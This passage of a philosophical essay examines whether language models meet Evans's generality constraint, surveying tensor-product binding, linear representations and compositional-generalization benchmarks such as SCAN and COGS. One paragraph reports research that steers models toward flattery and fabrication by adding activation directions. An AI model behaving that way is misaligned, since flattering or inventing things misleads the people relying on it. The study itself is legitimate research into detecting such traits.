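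Wright objected that even a perfect match between causes and axioms might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the forms of words, not to their meanings. Alexander Miller replied that a theory that must yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. This reply defends the theory more than it defends the claim about the speaker, because a common cause for the ten sentences containing *a* could still be a state that registers only the word, not its meaning.

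The criterion also doesn't restrict the form of the shared states, as Heal shows with a thought experiment about hearts. If you could predict how other people's hearts will respond to climbing the stairs by testing a spare heart inside you, the size of the spare heart would affect one class of your predictions, and the resilience of its muscle would affect another. By Davies's criterion, you would have a tacit theory of the heart, although nothing in the spare heart resembles a sentence.

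### Distributed networks and lookup tables

Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with lookup tables, although the two work very differently. A lookup table fails the criterion because each entry works alone. A distributed network uses shared machinery for every sentence, but it seems to fail as well. Its information is spread over all its weights, and nearly every weight plays some part in handling every sentence, so it is hard to find a state that is at work in just the ten sentences containing *a*.

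Schröder found this counterintuitive and proposed a modified account of what makes a process causally systematic. He linked it to the idea that one structure can underlie several dispositions. Copper's free electrons, for example, make it good at conducting both heat and electricity. Similarly, a single set of weights could give a network one disposition for *a* and another for *b* without containing a separate part for either.

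This avoids ruling out distributed networks, but it makes it harder to tell when a network fails the requirement, since we could say that any set of weights is the basis of whatever dispositions we like. Revising the network offers a partial test, which is whether some change to its weights or activations alters how it handles all ten sentences about John and leaves the other ninety alone. Such a change may or may not exist, even if no separate piece of the network corresponds to *a*.

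### From the generality constraint to inner structure

Everything so far has been about understanding sentences, but the generality constraint is about thoughts, and Evans did not think that tacit knowledge of a language was a kind of belief. Wright explains the difference with a rat that avoids a food that has made it sick. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn their family, take a little each day to build up resistance, or serve it to an enemy. The rat's state is useful only for avoiding the food. Evans held that the state behind a speaker's understanding of *a* is similarly limited to speaking and understanding. So meeting the common-cause criterion for the word *a* does not settle whether a speaker has a concept of John.

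In his account of thoughts, Evans described concepts as abilities and avoided treating them as symbols in the head. An ability can have a single basis even if no symbol stands for it. A runner's fitness helps explain how she performs in every race, but her body need not contain a symbol that means "fit". Evans did think that the structure of a thought reflected something about the thinker. In a passage that Lievers quotes in *The Structure of Thoughts*, he says that knowing what it is for "*a* is F" to be true must be "the result of two pieces of knowledge", one about the object and one about the property.

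Lievers also sets out a rival derivation of the constraint, by Christopher Peacocke, which doesn't mention inner causes. For Peacocke, to have a concept is to know what it is for something to be what the concept refers to. Someone who can think that *a* is F has this knowledge about *a* and about F, and also grasps what it means to combine them. If they also have the concept *b*, they already know everything they need to understand what it would be for *b* to be F. Lievers finds this too abstract, because it says little about how our basic thoughts depend on perception. But if the derivation works, a thinker can meet the constraint however their brain stores what they know.

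Davies thought that we could get from the constraint to inner structure by adding a premise about inference. He gave the argument in 1991, in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*. With an example about vets, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that Sally is a vet has the concept *vet*, and can apply it to anyone else they can think about. (This is the generality constraint.)
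2. Having the concept involves being ready to draw certain inferences because of their form. If you conclude that Sally treats animals because she is a vet, you must be ready to conclude the same about Mary.
3. If you draw all these inferences because of their form, they have a common cause, a single mechanism that leads from the thought that someone is a vet to the thought that they treat animals.
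4. A single mechanism can respond to all your thoughts about vets only if the inner states behind those thoughts share some property that sets it off.
5. A property that goes with what a state means, and also determines what the state causes, is a syntactic property. So the states behind your thoughts have a syntax, as they would if you thought in an inner language.

Davies doubted that neural networks have strictly shared states of this kind, and he worried about what this would mean for people. If the brain turned out to be such a network, this would at least appear to conflict with our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers.

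The second premise already goes beyond the constraint, which covers which thoughts you can have, not what you conclude from them. Schröder attacked two later steps. First, he argued that Davies begged the question in claiming that thought is causally systematic. Someone who doubts that thoughts have structured causes can agree that you treat Sally and Mary alike but deny that a single mechanism must be responsible. Second, he argued that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to lead to a language of thought. A vending machine accepts all quarters because they weigh the same, but weight is not a component that we could move from one quarter to another. At most, then, the argument shows that the states behind thoughts about vets share something that affects what follows. That would still be worth knowing about a language model, because the states of a list-like system share no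 such feature.

### If behavior is enough

Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, points out that we can read Evans's constraint as a demand on a thinker's architecture or as a condition on when it makes sense to attribute a thought to a creature. On the second reading, if a creature's behavior fits the thought that *a* is F but could never fit any related thought, such as that *b* is F, we have no good reason to mention *a* and F when we describe it. Andy Clark took a view of this sort, holding that what needs explaining is the systematic behavior that entitles us to ascribe thoughts. Daniel Dennett went further and treated beliefs as patterns in behavior, so that it would be a mistake to ask which inner state is the belief.

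Even on this reading, sentences may not be enough behavior. *Talking Our Way to Systematicity* (Salje, 2019) examines the argument that our thought must be fully systematic because the language we express it in is. Salje tries three ways of formulating a principle that would let us infer this about thought from language, finds the task much harder than it looks, and advises against relying on the argument. The argument concerns people, who everyone agrees have thoughts to express, and we can't assume that a model has any.

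Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, agrees with Davies that beliefs are inner causes but denies that this tells us anything about architecture, and names Davies's 1991 paper as one of the targets. Egan's main opponents, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, argued that in a distributed network no identifiable part represents any one proposition, and that if human memory works like that, there are no such things as beliefs. Egan replies that a state can spread across a network and still have effects, and draws a comparison with the gene for sickle cell anemia. In molecular genetics the gene is a distinct thing with a distinct effect, but the chemical structures that make it up may not form a significant unit for biochemistry. Nobody infers from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease. In the same way, your belief that Sally is a vet might cause you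 to call her about your dog even if no theory of neural networks would pick out the states that make up the belief.

These views differ greatly on how much evidence from inside a model matters. If Davies is right, such evidence could overrule behavior. A model might answer every question about vets correctly, and we would still have to deny that it had the concept if its states for "Sally is a vet" and "Mary is a vet" had nothing relevant in common. For Dennett, no discovery about a model's insides could overrule behavior that really was systematic. But he then seems to have to credit Block's lookup machine with thoughts, or find some reason to exclude it. The machine's list would even include conversations in which someone teaches it a new name and then tests it on ten sentences. On Egan's view, something inside has to cause the behavior, but a failure to find neat, separate causes proves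 very little.

Even someone who thinks that behavior is enough has a practical use for internal evidence. We test a model on only some of the combinations it could face. We have a reason to expect success on the rest if the model handles the tested ones using shared states, but not if it uses a separate routine for each. The patterns of acquisition, loss and revision are useful to both sides because they show up in behavior. Clark can count them as part of what makes an interpretation correct, and Davies can treat them as signs of the underlying causes.

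### Whether recombination is enough for concepts

Suppose that experiments find states for Mary and for *short* in a language model, and that these states recombine freely. On a minimalist view of concepts, this is enough to make them concepts, whatever else the model can or can't do with them.

Camp also requires that thinkers be able to think independently of any particular stimulus. A creature might be able to represent any kind of food in any direction, but only while the food was present. It would have a full grid of representations but couldn't use most of them when they would help, such as when planning how to get food it can't see. It would be in much the same position as the rat, whose state has only one use.

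Whether a language model meets this condition depends on what we count as a stimulus. If any input counts, a model fails, because it runs only when it has text to process. But people also think about things because somebody asked. If the condition is instead that a thought can occur without its object being present and without a sentence that already expresses it, models come much closer to meeting it. For example, a model asked to describe Mary's week may write that she couldn't reach a shelf because she is short, even though nobody had mentioned her height.

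Martínez-Manrique draws on Camp to argue that there are two kinds of concepts, each with its own sort of systematicity. Both kinds are central to thinking and justify attributing beliefs, but only one kind recombines in the unrestricted way that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If that is right, a model whose states recombine only within limits could still have concepts.

Knowing that a system has concepts doesn't tell us how it gets from one thought to the next. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In people, the thought of Paris may bring France to mind because the two are linked, without any rule or reasoning. Unlike inference, association doesn't respond to reasons. If you vomit after eating lutefisk, the smell may make you feel sick for years, even if you learn that somebody had poisoned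 that particular plate.

This suggests a test. Gottlieb and colleagues count a transition between thoughts as associative if extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change it. In extinction, two things that used to go together stop doing so, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food arrives. In counterconditioning, an old response acquires a new value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard. They then apply the test to the ways people change a model's behavior. Further training on text is extinction, because a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough sentences in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings is counterconditioning. They set aside temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, because adjusting it doesn't act on any particular transition.

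Conversation is the difficult case, because a model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that this doesn't look much like association. They answer that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. They conclude that nothing you type can give the model a new belief, and that without one it can't be acting on your reason.

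That answer depends on a narrow view of where a model's reasons can be located. At the start of their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. A passing judgment could be in the activations, which change with every word you type. Egan suggests a similar division for networks in general, with standing beliefs in the connection strengths and momentary ones in the current activity. If a model can judge, for the length of a conversation, that Baltimore is not in Texas, it is not obvious why that judgment couldn't be its reason for withdrawing the claim that Baltimore is the capital of Texas.

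The test also classifies training methods regardless of what they change. Suppose we trained a model on the single sentence that *a* is Jim and bald, and it then took all ten sentences containing *a* to be about Jim. Gottlieb and colleagues would have to call this extinction or counterconditioning, just as if only one sentence had changed. But whether one sentence changes or all ten do is what distinguishes a list from a system with reusable parts.

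Their thesis is compatible with recombination. They point out that associations can link thoughts that have a full sentence-like structure, even though that structure plays no part in the move from one thought to the next. A model could therefore use the same state for *vet* with both Sally and Mary, and still pass from "Sally is a vet" to "Sally treats animals" only because sentences like the second often follow sentences like the first. The step would be an inference of the kind Davies had in mind only if the shared state for *vet* produced it.

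## What could serve as a recombinable part in a neural network

An inference about Sally can come from a shared state for *vet* only if the network has such a state. We can point to the word "vet" in a written sentence, but it is harder to say what would correspond to a word in a network, whose states are long lists of numbers.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing in the neural networks of the time could serve as a recombinable part. They compared two machines that infer A from A&B. One, which they called Classical, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The other is a small network in which activity in a node labeled "A&B" causes activity in a node labeled "A". Tokens of "A&B" on the tape "literally contain, as proper parts" tokens of "A", whereas the network's "A&B" node affects its "A" node but doesn't contain it. The labels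 are only for our benefit, and changing them wouldn't change how the network runs.

The tape machine needs only one rule for all conjunctions because the rule can pick out the parts of any expression, whereas the network needs a separate connection for each conjunction. The network could therefore infer P from P&Q&R but not from P&Q, or draw such inferences only when it acquired the premises on a particular day of the week. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that real minds never have gaps like these, and that a theory of the mind should explain why.

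McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, restates the resulting dilemma. If networks can't explain why thought is systematic, they fail as a theory of the mind's architecture. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of network parts, they are not an alternative to the language of thought. The second outcome was unwelcome to people who wanted networks to replace mental symbols, but it would be good news for anyone hoping that a language model meets the generality constraint. A trained network may have few states that literally contain their parts, so it matters here whether recombination requires such states.

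A recombinable part must mean something itself, so spreading a state over many units is not enough to give it such parts. Not every set of meaningful features will do either. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents John's loving the girl with the features *John-agent*, *loves* and *the-girl-patient*, where the agent does the loving and the patient is loved. If these features are basic, *John-agent* is no more closely related to *John-patient* than it is to *has-a-handle*, so a network could have *John-agent* without having *John-patient*.

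### Recoverable parts

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, replied that a whole can have parts without containing them. He used an example from logic in which numbers stand for expressions. Let 3 stand for "not" and 5 for the sentence P. We can then code "not P" as

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$$

To recover the parts, we count how many times 2 and 3 divide into 1944, which gives 3 and 5. The numeral "1944" contains neither of these digits. Van Gelder observes that every 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" does.

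He wrote that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He called schemes that preserve their parts, like written English, concatenative. A scheme like the number code, which does not preserve its parts, is only functionally compositional. It needs general, effective and reliable procedures for building wholes from parts and recovering the parts.

The word "general" is essential. Suppose we gave each of ten thousand sentences an arbitrary serial number and kept a table listing the words in each one. We could recover a sentence's words from its number, but only because the table had an entry for that sentence, so the system is list-like. With the number code, by contrast, the same procedure would also decode an expression nobody had written before.

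### Binding John and Mary to their roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how a network could do something similar with lists of numbers. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Suppose a network represents John as (1,0) and Mary as (0,1). The easiest way to represent both at once is to add the lists, but this loses track of who loves whom:

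$$\text{John} + \text{Mary} = (1,1) = \text{Mary} + \text{John}$$

Both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" come out as (1,1), and adding a list for "loves" to each wouldn't help.

Smolensky's solution is to bind each name to its role before adding. Let the agent role be (1,0) and the patient role (0,1). To bind a name to a role, we multiply every number in the name's list by every number in the role's list and arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the name and a column for each number in the role. The result is the tensor product, written ⊗:

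$$\text{John} \otimes \text{agent} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Mary} \otimes \text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two bindings gives the matrix for "John loves Mary", and the same procedure with the roles exchanged gives a different one for "Mary loves John":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

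To find out who does the loving, we multiply the matrix by the agent list. This picks out the left-hand column, which is (1,0), or John, in the first matrix and (0,1), or Mary, in the second. (The verb is missing because it is the same in both. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes the full version, which binds "loves" and "Mary" to their positions, adds them, and then binds the result to the position of the predicate, so that the output of one binding becomes the input to another.)

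With these codes, each cell of the matrix stands for one name in one role, and the top left cell is the same *John-agent* feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. But here the cell gets its value from a rule that combines a list for John with a list for the agent role. The same rule combines the same list for John with the list for the patient role to produce *John-patient*.

The codes don't have to be so tidy. Let John be (2,1), Mary (1,2), the agent role (1,1) and the patient role (1,−1). Then "John loves Mary" is

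$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we multiply the matrix by the agent list and halve the answer, we get (2,1), which is John's list. Doing the same with the patient list gives (1,2), which is Mary's. We can recover both lists this way even though neither is a row or column of the matrix.

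Smolensky proved that this is always exact when the role lists are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. But the lists we read with may have to differ from the role lists. Suppose we use the tidy codes again but change the patient role to (0.6, 0.8), which is similar to the agent role. Reading with the agent list then gives John plus six tenths of Mary, while reading with (1, −0.75) gives John alone.

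A network with more roles than dimensions can't avoid some interference. Smolensky estimated the amount for random role lists of equal length. With about a thousand dimensions, each wrong name appears at about 2.5 percent of the strength of the right one, so a structure can hold about forty bindings before the wrong names together are as strong as the right one. He considered this estimate very conservative because the errors partly cancel.

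### Whether recoverable parts can cause anything

Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's matrices represent structure but don't have it, because the recoverable parts aren't present in them. As Aydede reports, they required a Classical constituent to be present whenever the whole is, just as the word "John" is present whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". John's list isn't present in the last matrix above. We can calculate it, but they argued that the network's processes can't be sensitive to it, because something absent can't cause anything.

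One answer is to look at what operations on the matrix can do. If we reverse the signs in the right-hand column, we get

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is exactly the matrix for "Mary loves John". The operation exchanges agent and patient without first extracting either name, and it would do the same for any two names. We can also replace John. Let Sally be (0,3). Sally's list minus John's is (−2,2), and binding this difference to the agent role gives a matrix that turns "John loves Mary" into "Sally loves Mary" when we add it. The same addition works whoever the patient is. So John's list makes the same difference to every matrix in which he is the agent, which is close to what the common-cause criterion asks for, even though no matrix contains it.

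Aydede gives a more general reply. For a process to respond to structure, the state it acts on must have physical properties that encode its kind of structure and its constituents, and the process must respond to those properties. Preserving each part intact is one way to achieve this, and Aydede sees no reason it should be the only one. He thinks the reply ultimately favors Fodor's side, because if such networks really do process their states according to structure, they have a language of thought, of a new and interesting kind. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, also uses Smolensky's model against Fodor, Pylyshyn and McLaughlin, but to show that networks can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical architecture.

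Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, accepts that van Gelder's compressed states have no parts, but doubts that a system could reason with them directly. He imagines little people in the head who write sentences on tiny blackboards and abbreviate them to save space, but have to write them out in full again before they can draw a conclusion. Lormand thinks networks would likewise have to expand their compressed states into ordinary structured symbols to make inferences.

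An experiment by David Chalmers, which Aydede describes, counts against this. Chalmers took compressed representations of active and passive English sentences and trained a second network to turn one kind directly into the other. The network also succeeded with sentences that were not in its training data. Aydede notes that serious technical difficulties remain, and changing a sentence's voice is much simpler than planning breakfast, but the experiment shows that a network can sometimes transform a structure without unpacking it.

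Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's claim to have solved the problem in principle. Tensor products show that a network can recombine parts, but part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint still holds, because nothing about networks guarantees that a given one will. Smolensky chose his role lists and binding rule, whereas a language model has only whatever training produced.

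### A different coffee for every cup

So far, the same list has represented John in every sentence. In "Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge" (1989), Martin Davies argued that networks with distributed representations generally have a family of similar patterns for each predicate rather than a single pattern, so the sentences containing that predicate share a cause only approximately.

The standard example comes from Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*. Suppose a network represents a cup with coffee by switching on units for features such as *upright container*, *hot liquid* and *burnt odor*. To find its representation of coffee, we subtract the features of an empty cup. Lormand describes what remains as a hot brown liquid with a burnt odor and curved sides, touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee instead leaves burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder,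 and starting with a coffee tree leaves brown beans hanging in mid-air. Smolensky concluded that only a family resemblance unites these patterns.

Lormand thinks this misdescribes what the patterns represent. The first is a constant representation of hot brown liquid touching porcelain, and the network hasn't represented coffee. To represent coffee, it would have to treat the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same kind of stuff. Resemblance among the patterns isn't enough unless it affects what the network does.

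The patterns (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1) show what this would involve. Any two share a feature, but no feature belongs to all three. A later unit that activates when at least two of the three numbers are 1 would respond to all three patterns in the same way, and the rest of the network could use that unit as its state for coffee. If no later part of the network responds to the patterns in the same way, their similarity is only something an observer has noticed. Lormand asks why a state that the network used in this way wouldn't be a context-independent representation of coffee.

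Fodor and Pylyshyn had a different worry, that approximate sharing would invalidate some inferences. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stood for slightly different relations in the two premises, the conclusion wouldn't follow, even if both relations were transitive. *Furrier than* is transitive, like *slower than*, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

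But they didn't demand perfect constancy either. Under their principle, a word makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. They also describe a harmless kind of variation. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed, but "good" can mean the same in both cases, roughly that the thing satisfies our usual interest in things of its kind. You can therefore know that a good flurg satisfies our interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is. The word's constant meaning and its context together determine the variation, so it extends to new cases.

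Evans's constraint allows this sort of variation. The state for F can differ in many ways between the thought that *a* is F and the thought that *b* is F, as long as it represents the same property and supports the inferences that depend on that property. For example, a language model's activation for "coffee" may also carry information about the cup. This is fine if later layers can use the information about the coffee without being affected by the information about the cup. It would be a problem if the model had to learn separately for each container that coffee keeps people awake.

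### Operations that work on any content

A constant state for coffee is of little use if the network can process it only in combinations it has already learned. In "Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks" (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguished content-specific computations, which depend on what the representations are about, from computations that work whatever the contents are. A network that has learned to go from a picture of stripes and hooves to "zebra" has learned something about zebras, and the same step would be a mistake if the representations stood for other things. Inferring P from P&Q works for any contents, as does putting an item into memory and retrieving it later. Shea argued that basic deep networks rely on the content-specific kind and that human conceptual reasoning uses both.

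Recombination needs some computations that don't depend on content. A network with a separate transition for each pair of a name and a predicate would work like a list, and it would have no transitions for a new name. Smolensky's binding rule multiplies any name by any role, and the sign reversal that exchanges lover and loved works even for people the network has never encountered.

Many useful steps rely on specific knowledge but apply generally. For example, the step from being a vet to treating animals depends on what vets do, but it should work for any vet. A transformer's attention heads seem well suited to providing this generality, because the table of weights $V$ acts on whatever list a position holds. But a head may pass on only some kinds of information, or work only when certain words are present, so we can't conclude from the design alone that a trained model combines its concepts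 generally.

### Concepts as directions

The most widely discussed candidate for the role of Smolensky's lists in a trained language model is a direction in activation space. If each activation is a list of a thousand numbers, we can think of it as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the model represents concepts as directions in this space, so making a person taller in the model's representation means moving the point in the same direction, whoever the person is.

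The idea became popular in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in a space of word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch distinguished three claims that people often confuse. A concept might be a direction in which pairs of words differ, a direction from which a simple classifier can read the concept, or a direction that changes the model's output when we add it to an activation. Only the third claim is directly about what the model does with the concept.

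The hypothesis makes a definite prediction about Evans's grid. Let $x(a, F)$ be the activation at the end of a sentence saying that *a* is F. If the individual and the property each contribute a fixed list, then

$$x(a, F) - x(a, G) \;\approx\; x(b, F) - x(b, G)$$

The step from "Sally is short" to "Sally is tall" should be the same as the step from "Mary is short" to "Mary is tall". We could then measure the step with Sally and apply it to Mary. In a list-like system, we would have no reason to expect the two steps to be the same.

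However, addition alone brings back the problem with John and Mary. If the last activation in "Sally is tall and Mary is short" were just the sum of the lists for Sally, Mary, *tall* and *short*, it would be the same for "Sally is short and Mary is tall." A model that recombines directions also has to bind them, perhaps by using its separate word positions, and experiments on trained models have found mechanisms for binding.

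Some recent evidence supports the hypothesis. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it answered other questions made the trait appear in its answers. A single direction thus had a similar effect across many topics, as a reusable state for a predicate should. But adding too much of it also made the models worse at unrelated tasks. Also, a direction that pushes a model toward flattery need not be the one it uses to represent somebody else as a flatterer.

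Other findings suggest that one direction per concept is too simple. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. When they intervened on the circle, they found that models use it to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis but not against recombination, since a position on a circle can be just as reusable as a direction, and Smolensky's method would bind either to a role.

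A result from early 2026 is more awkward. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues tracked directions that separate statements a model treats as factual from those it doesn't. During a conversation, statements relevant to it could move from one side to the other, while general facts mostly stayed where they were. Pushing the activations in the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Some of this might be like the variation in "good", with the model representing what counts as true in the story or role it has been given. If so, the change should be predictable from the context and carry over to new statements. If not, the same direction would have different functions in different contexts, and finding it in two sentences wouldn't show that they shared a part.

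## What behavior on new combinations can show

A model that reuses its states for *Mary* and *short* should be able to handle a sentence that combines them even if that sentence was not in its training data, while a model that stores whole sentences should not be able to. A model's answers to carefully chosen questions can therefore be evidence against particular explanations of how it works, even though fluent output in general reveals little about what happens inside it.

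### What makes a good test

Suppose we want to find out whether a model can combine *marzipan* with *walrus*, and we ask it whether a marzipan walrus eats clams. This only works if the combination is missing from the training data, because otherwise the model might remember what somebody wrote about it. (A stone lion would be a poor choice, since so many libraries have them.)

The answer also has to depend on the whole phrase. Asking whether hungry walruses have tusks wouldn't test this, because a model could ignore "hungry" and answer from what it knows about walruses. A model could still answer the question about clams correctly by saying no to any question about marzipan, so we should also ask whether a marzipan walrus might attract ants.

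Shortcuts like this are easy to miss. Psychologists used to test whether animals understand sameness by showing them a matching pair, such as two red shapes, and letting them choose between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. Some animals chose correctly, but Mike Young and colleagues found that certain animals were responding only to how varied the items were. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* to warn that tests of neural networks often have the same flaw.

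### Hadley's three levels

In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity by how much the new sentences differ from those in training.

| Level | Sentences in training | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. |
| Quasi-systematicity | The same three, and "Jim knows that John loves Mary." | Jim knows that Mary loves John. |
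| Strong | The same four, and "John loves Sally," with "Sally" never a subject. | Sally loves John. |

A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations if each word is in a position it also had in training. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this with sentences inside other sentences. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions they never had in training, and Hadley thought that only strong systematicity came close to what people do.

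Evans's grid, read as a set of sentences, requires only the weak level. Anyone who has learned from "Sally is tall" and "Mary is short" has already met "Sally" as a subject and "short" as a predicate. Weak tests therefore can't detect the fault that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn, which is that a network might have unrelated states for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. Such a network could learn each state separately and pass. It should fail a strong test in which it has met Sally only as the one who is loved, because it would have no state for Sally as the one who loves.

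### Success without shared parts, and failure with them

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioral systematicity, which concerns a model's answers, from representational systematicity, which concerns the internal states that produce them. In one of the three cases they describe, a model does well on a test that doesn't really require systematicity. We can't infer anything about the model's representations from its success, because a lookup machine could do as well.

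Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that a model's representations are systematic if it does well on a test that requires systematicity. Vegner and colleagues count such a result as evidence for anyone who accepts that inference, but think that only examining the model's internal states could prove that its representations are systematic. Someone might find a model that passes without systematic representations, which would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

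If a model fails a good test, it may lack the right representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. A young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists may not look for it because something else is more interesting. Vegner and colleagues cite a similar case from 2024, in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task with hidden variables that could combine in new ways. The researchers could read the variables off the model's activations, but the model didn't use them on unfamiliar combinations. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took the variables as its input.

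### SCAN: jumping twice

The surest way to know what a model has seen is to train it yourself. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their test, SCAN, requires the network to translate 20,910 commands, built from thirteen words, into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times.

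When Lake and Baroni trained on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 percent of the remainder right. Training on only 4 percent still gave about 93 percent accuracy. But most commands consist of two shorter ones joined by "and" or "after", and even when training covered just 2 percent of the commands, it included every shorter command that came up in the test, eight times each on average. The networks therefore mostly had to combine familiar halves, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version of the test measures only weak systematicity.

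Two other versions were much harder. In one, training used commands that take up to 22 actions, and the test used commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right. Its score rose to 60.2 percent when Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, so many of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point rather than from misinterpreting the words. In the other version, training included "jump" only by itself, while "run", "walk" and "look" appeared in all kinds of commands. The test used "jump" in commands such as "jump twice", which is easy for a person who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks did very poorly on this too. It also describes a later study in which another type of network did better on SCAN but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that the network hadn't fully learned any of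 the rules.

A good score on SCAN wouldn't have shown much either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization, and Vegner and colleagues read the paper as showing that simple modeling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations.

### COGS, ReCOGS and the trouble with notation

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, is closer to ordinary language than SCAN, whose commands have very little meaning. The model takes an English sentence and outputs a logical formula for its meaning. The formula for "Mia ate a cake" has three parts: Mia did some eating, something was eaten, and that thing was a cake. The middle part is `eat.theme(x_1, x_3)`, where `x_1` stands for the eating and `x_3` for the cake. The numbers are the positions of "ate" and "cake" in the sentence, counting from zero.

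Some of the test sentences put a familiar word in a new role, such as a name that had appeared only as a subject. Others have a new structure. A model that has seen "Noah ate the cake on the plate" might have to interpret "The cake on the plate burned", although no subject in its training had a phrase like "on the plate" attached. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists scores for nine earlier models, all of which scored 0 percent on sentences like this one. None scored above 35 percent on other new structures, such as deeper nesting of phrases and clauses. The same models scored between 53 and 99 percent on sentences that put a familiar word in a new role.

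Wu and colleagues suspected that the notation was partly to blame. They deleted the "x" and the underscore from the formulas, leaving only the number, which doesn't change the formulas' meaning. They then trained small transformers from scratch on each version. For names tested as objects, the average score rose from 62.4 to 81.1 percent when training had presented the names only in isolation, and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent when it had presented them as subjects. Their explanation is that the model had learned that a name is unlikely after a comma, because an "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the original training formulas, whereas "Emma", the most common name, follows one only 4,279 times.

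Changing the notation alone barely improved scores on sentences with new structures, so Wu and colleagues also altered the training sentences. Moving some objects to the front of the sentence raised the transformer's score on sentences like "The cake on the plate burned" from 0 to 18.6 percent. Adding a different kind of modifier to some training sentences, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised the score to 82.7 percent when the formulas labeled both kinds of modifier the same way, but only to 24.7 percent when the labels differed. These training sentences also showed the model that subjects can have modifiers, so some of the gain may come from an easier test.

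Making the test easier in this way is defensible. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner who has only seen modifiers on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects can't have them. If the training data don't determine the right answer, a wrong answer isn't evidence that the learner can't recombine what it knows.

Notation can also make a model look better than it is. Scores went up when other researchers replaced the COGS formulas with a version that has no variables. But in that version, the formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, without showing that they are the same zebra. The new notation had removed the need to keep track of this, which is called binding and is one of the hardest parts of the task.

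The word-level cases are less demanding than they seem. Although Vegner and colleagues count them as tests of strong systematicity because the words are in new positions, *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that they amount to filling in fixed templates. A model that has learned to treat all names alike can put "Paula" wherever "Emma" would go, without representing anything about "Paula" except that it is a name.

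### Practice at learning new words

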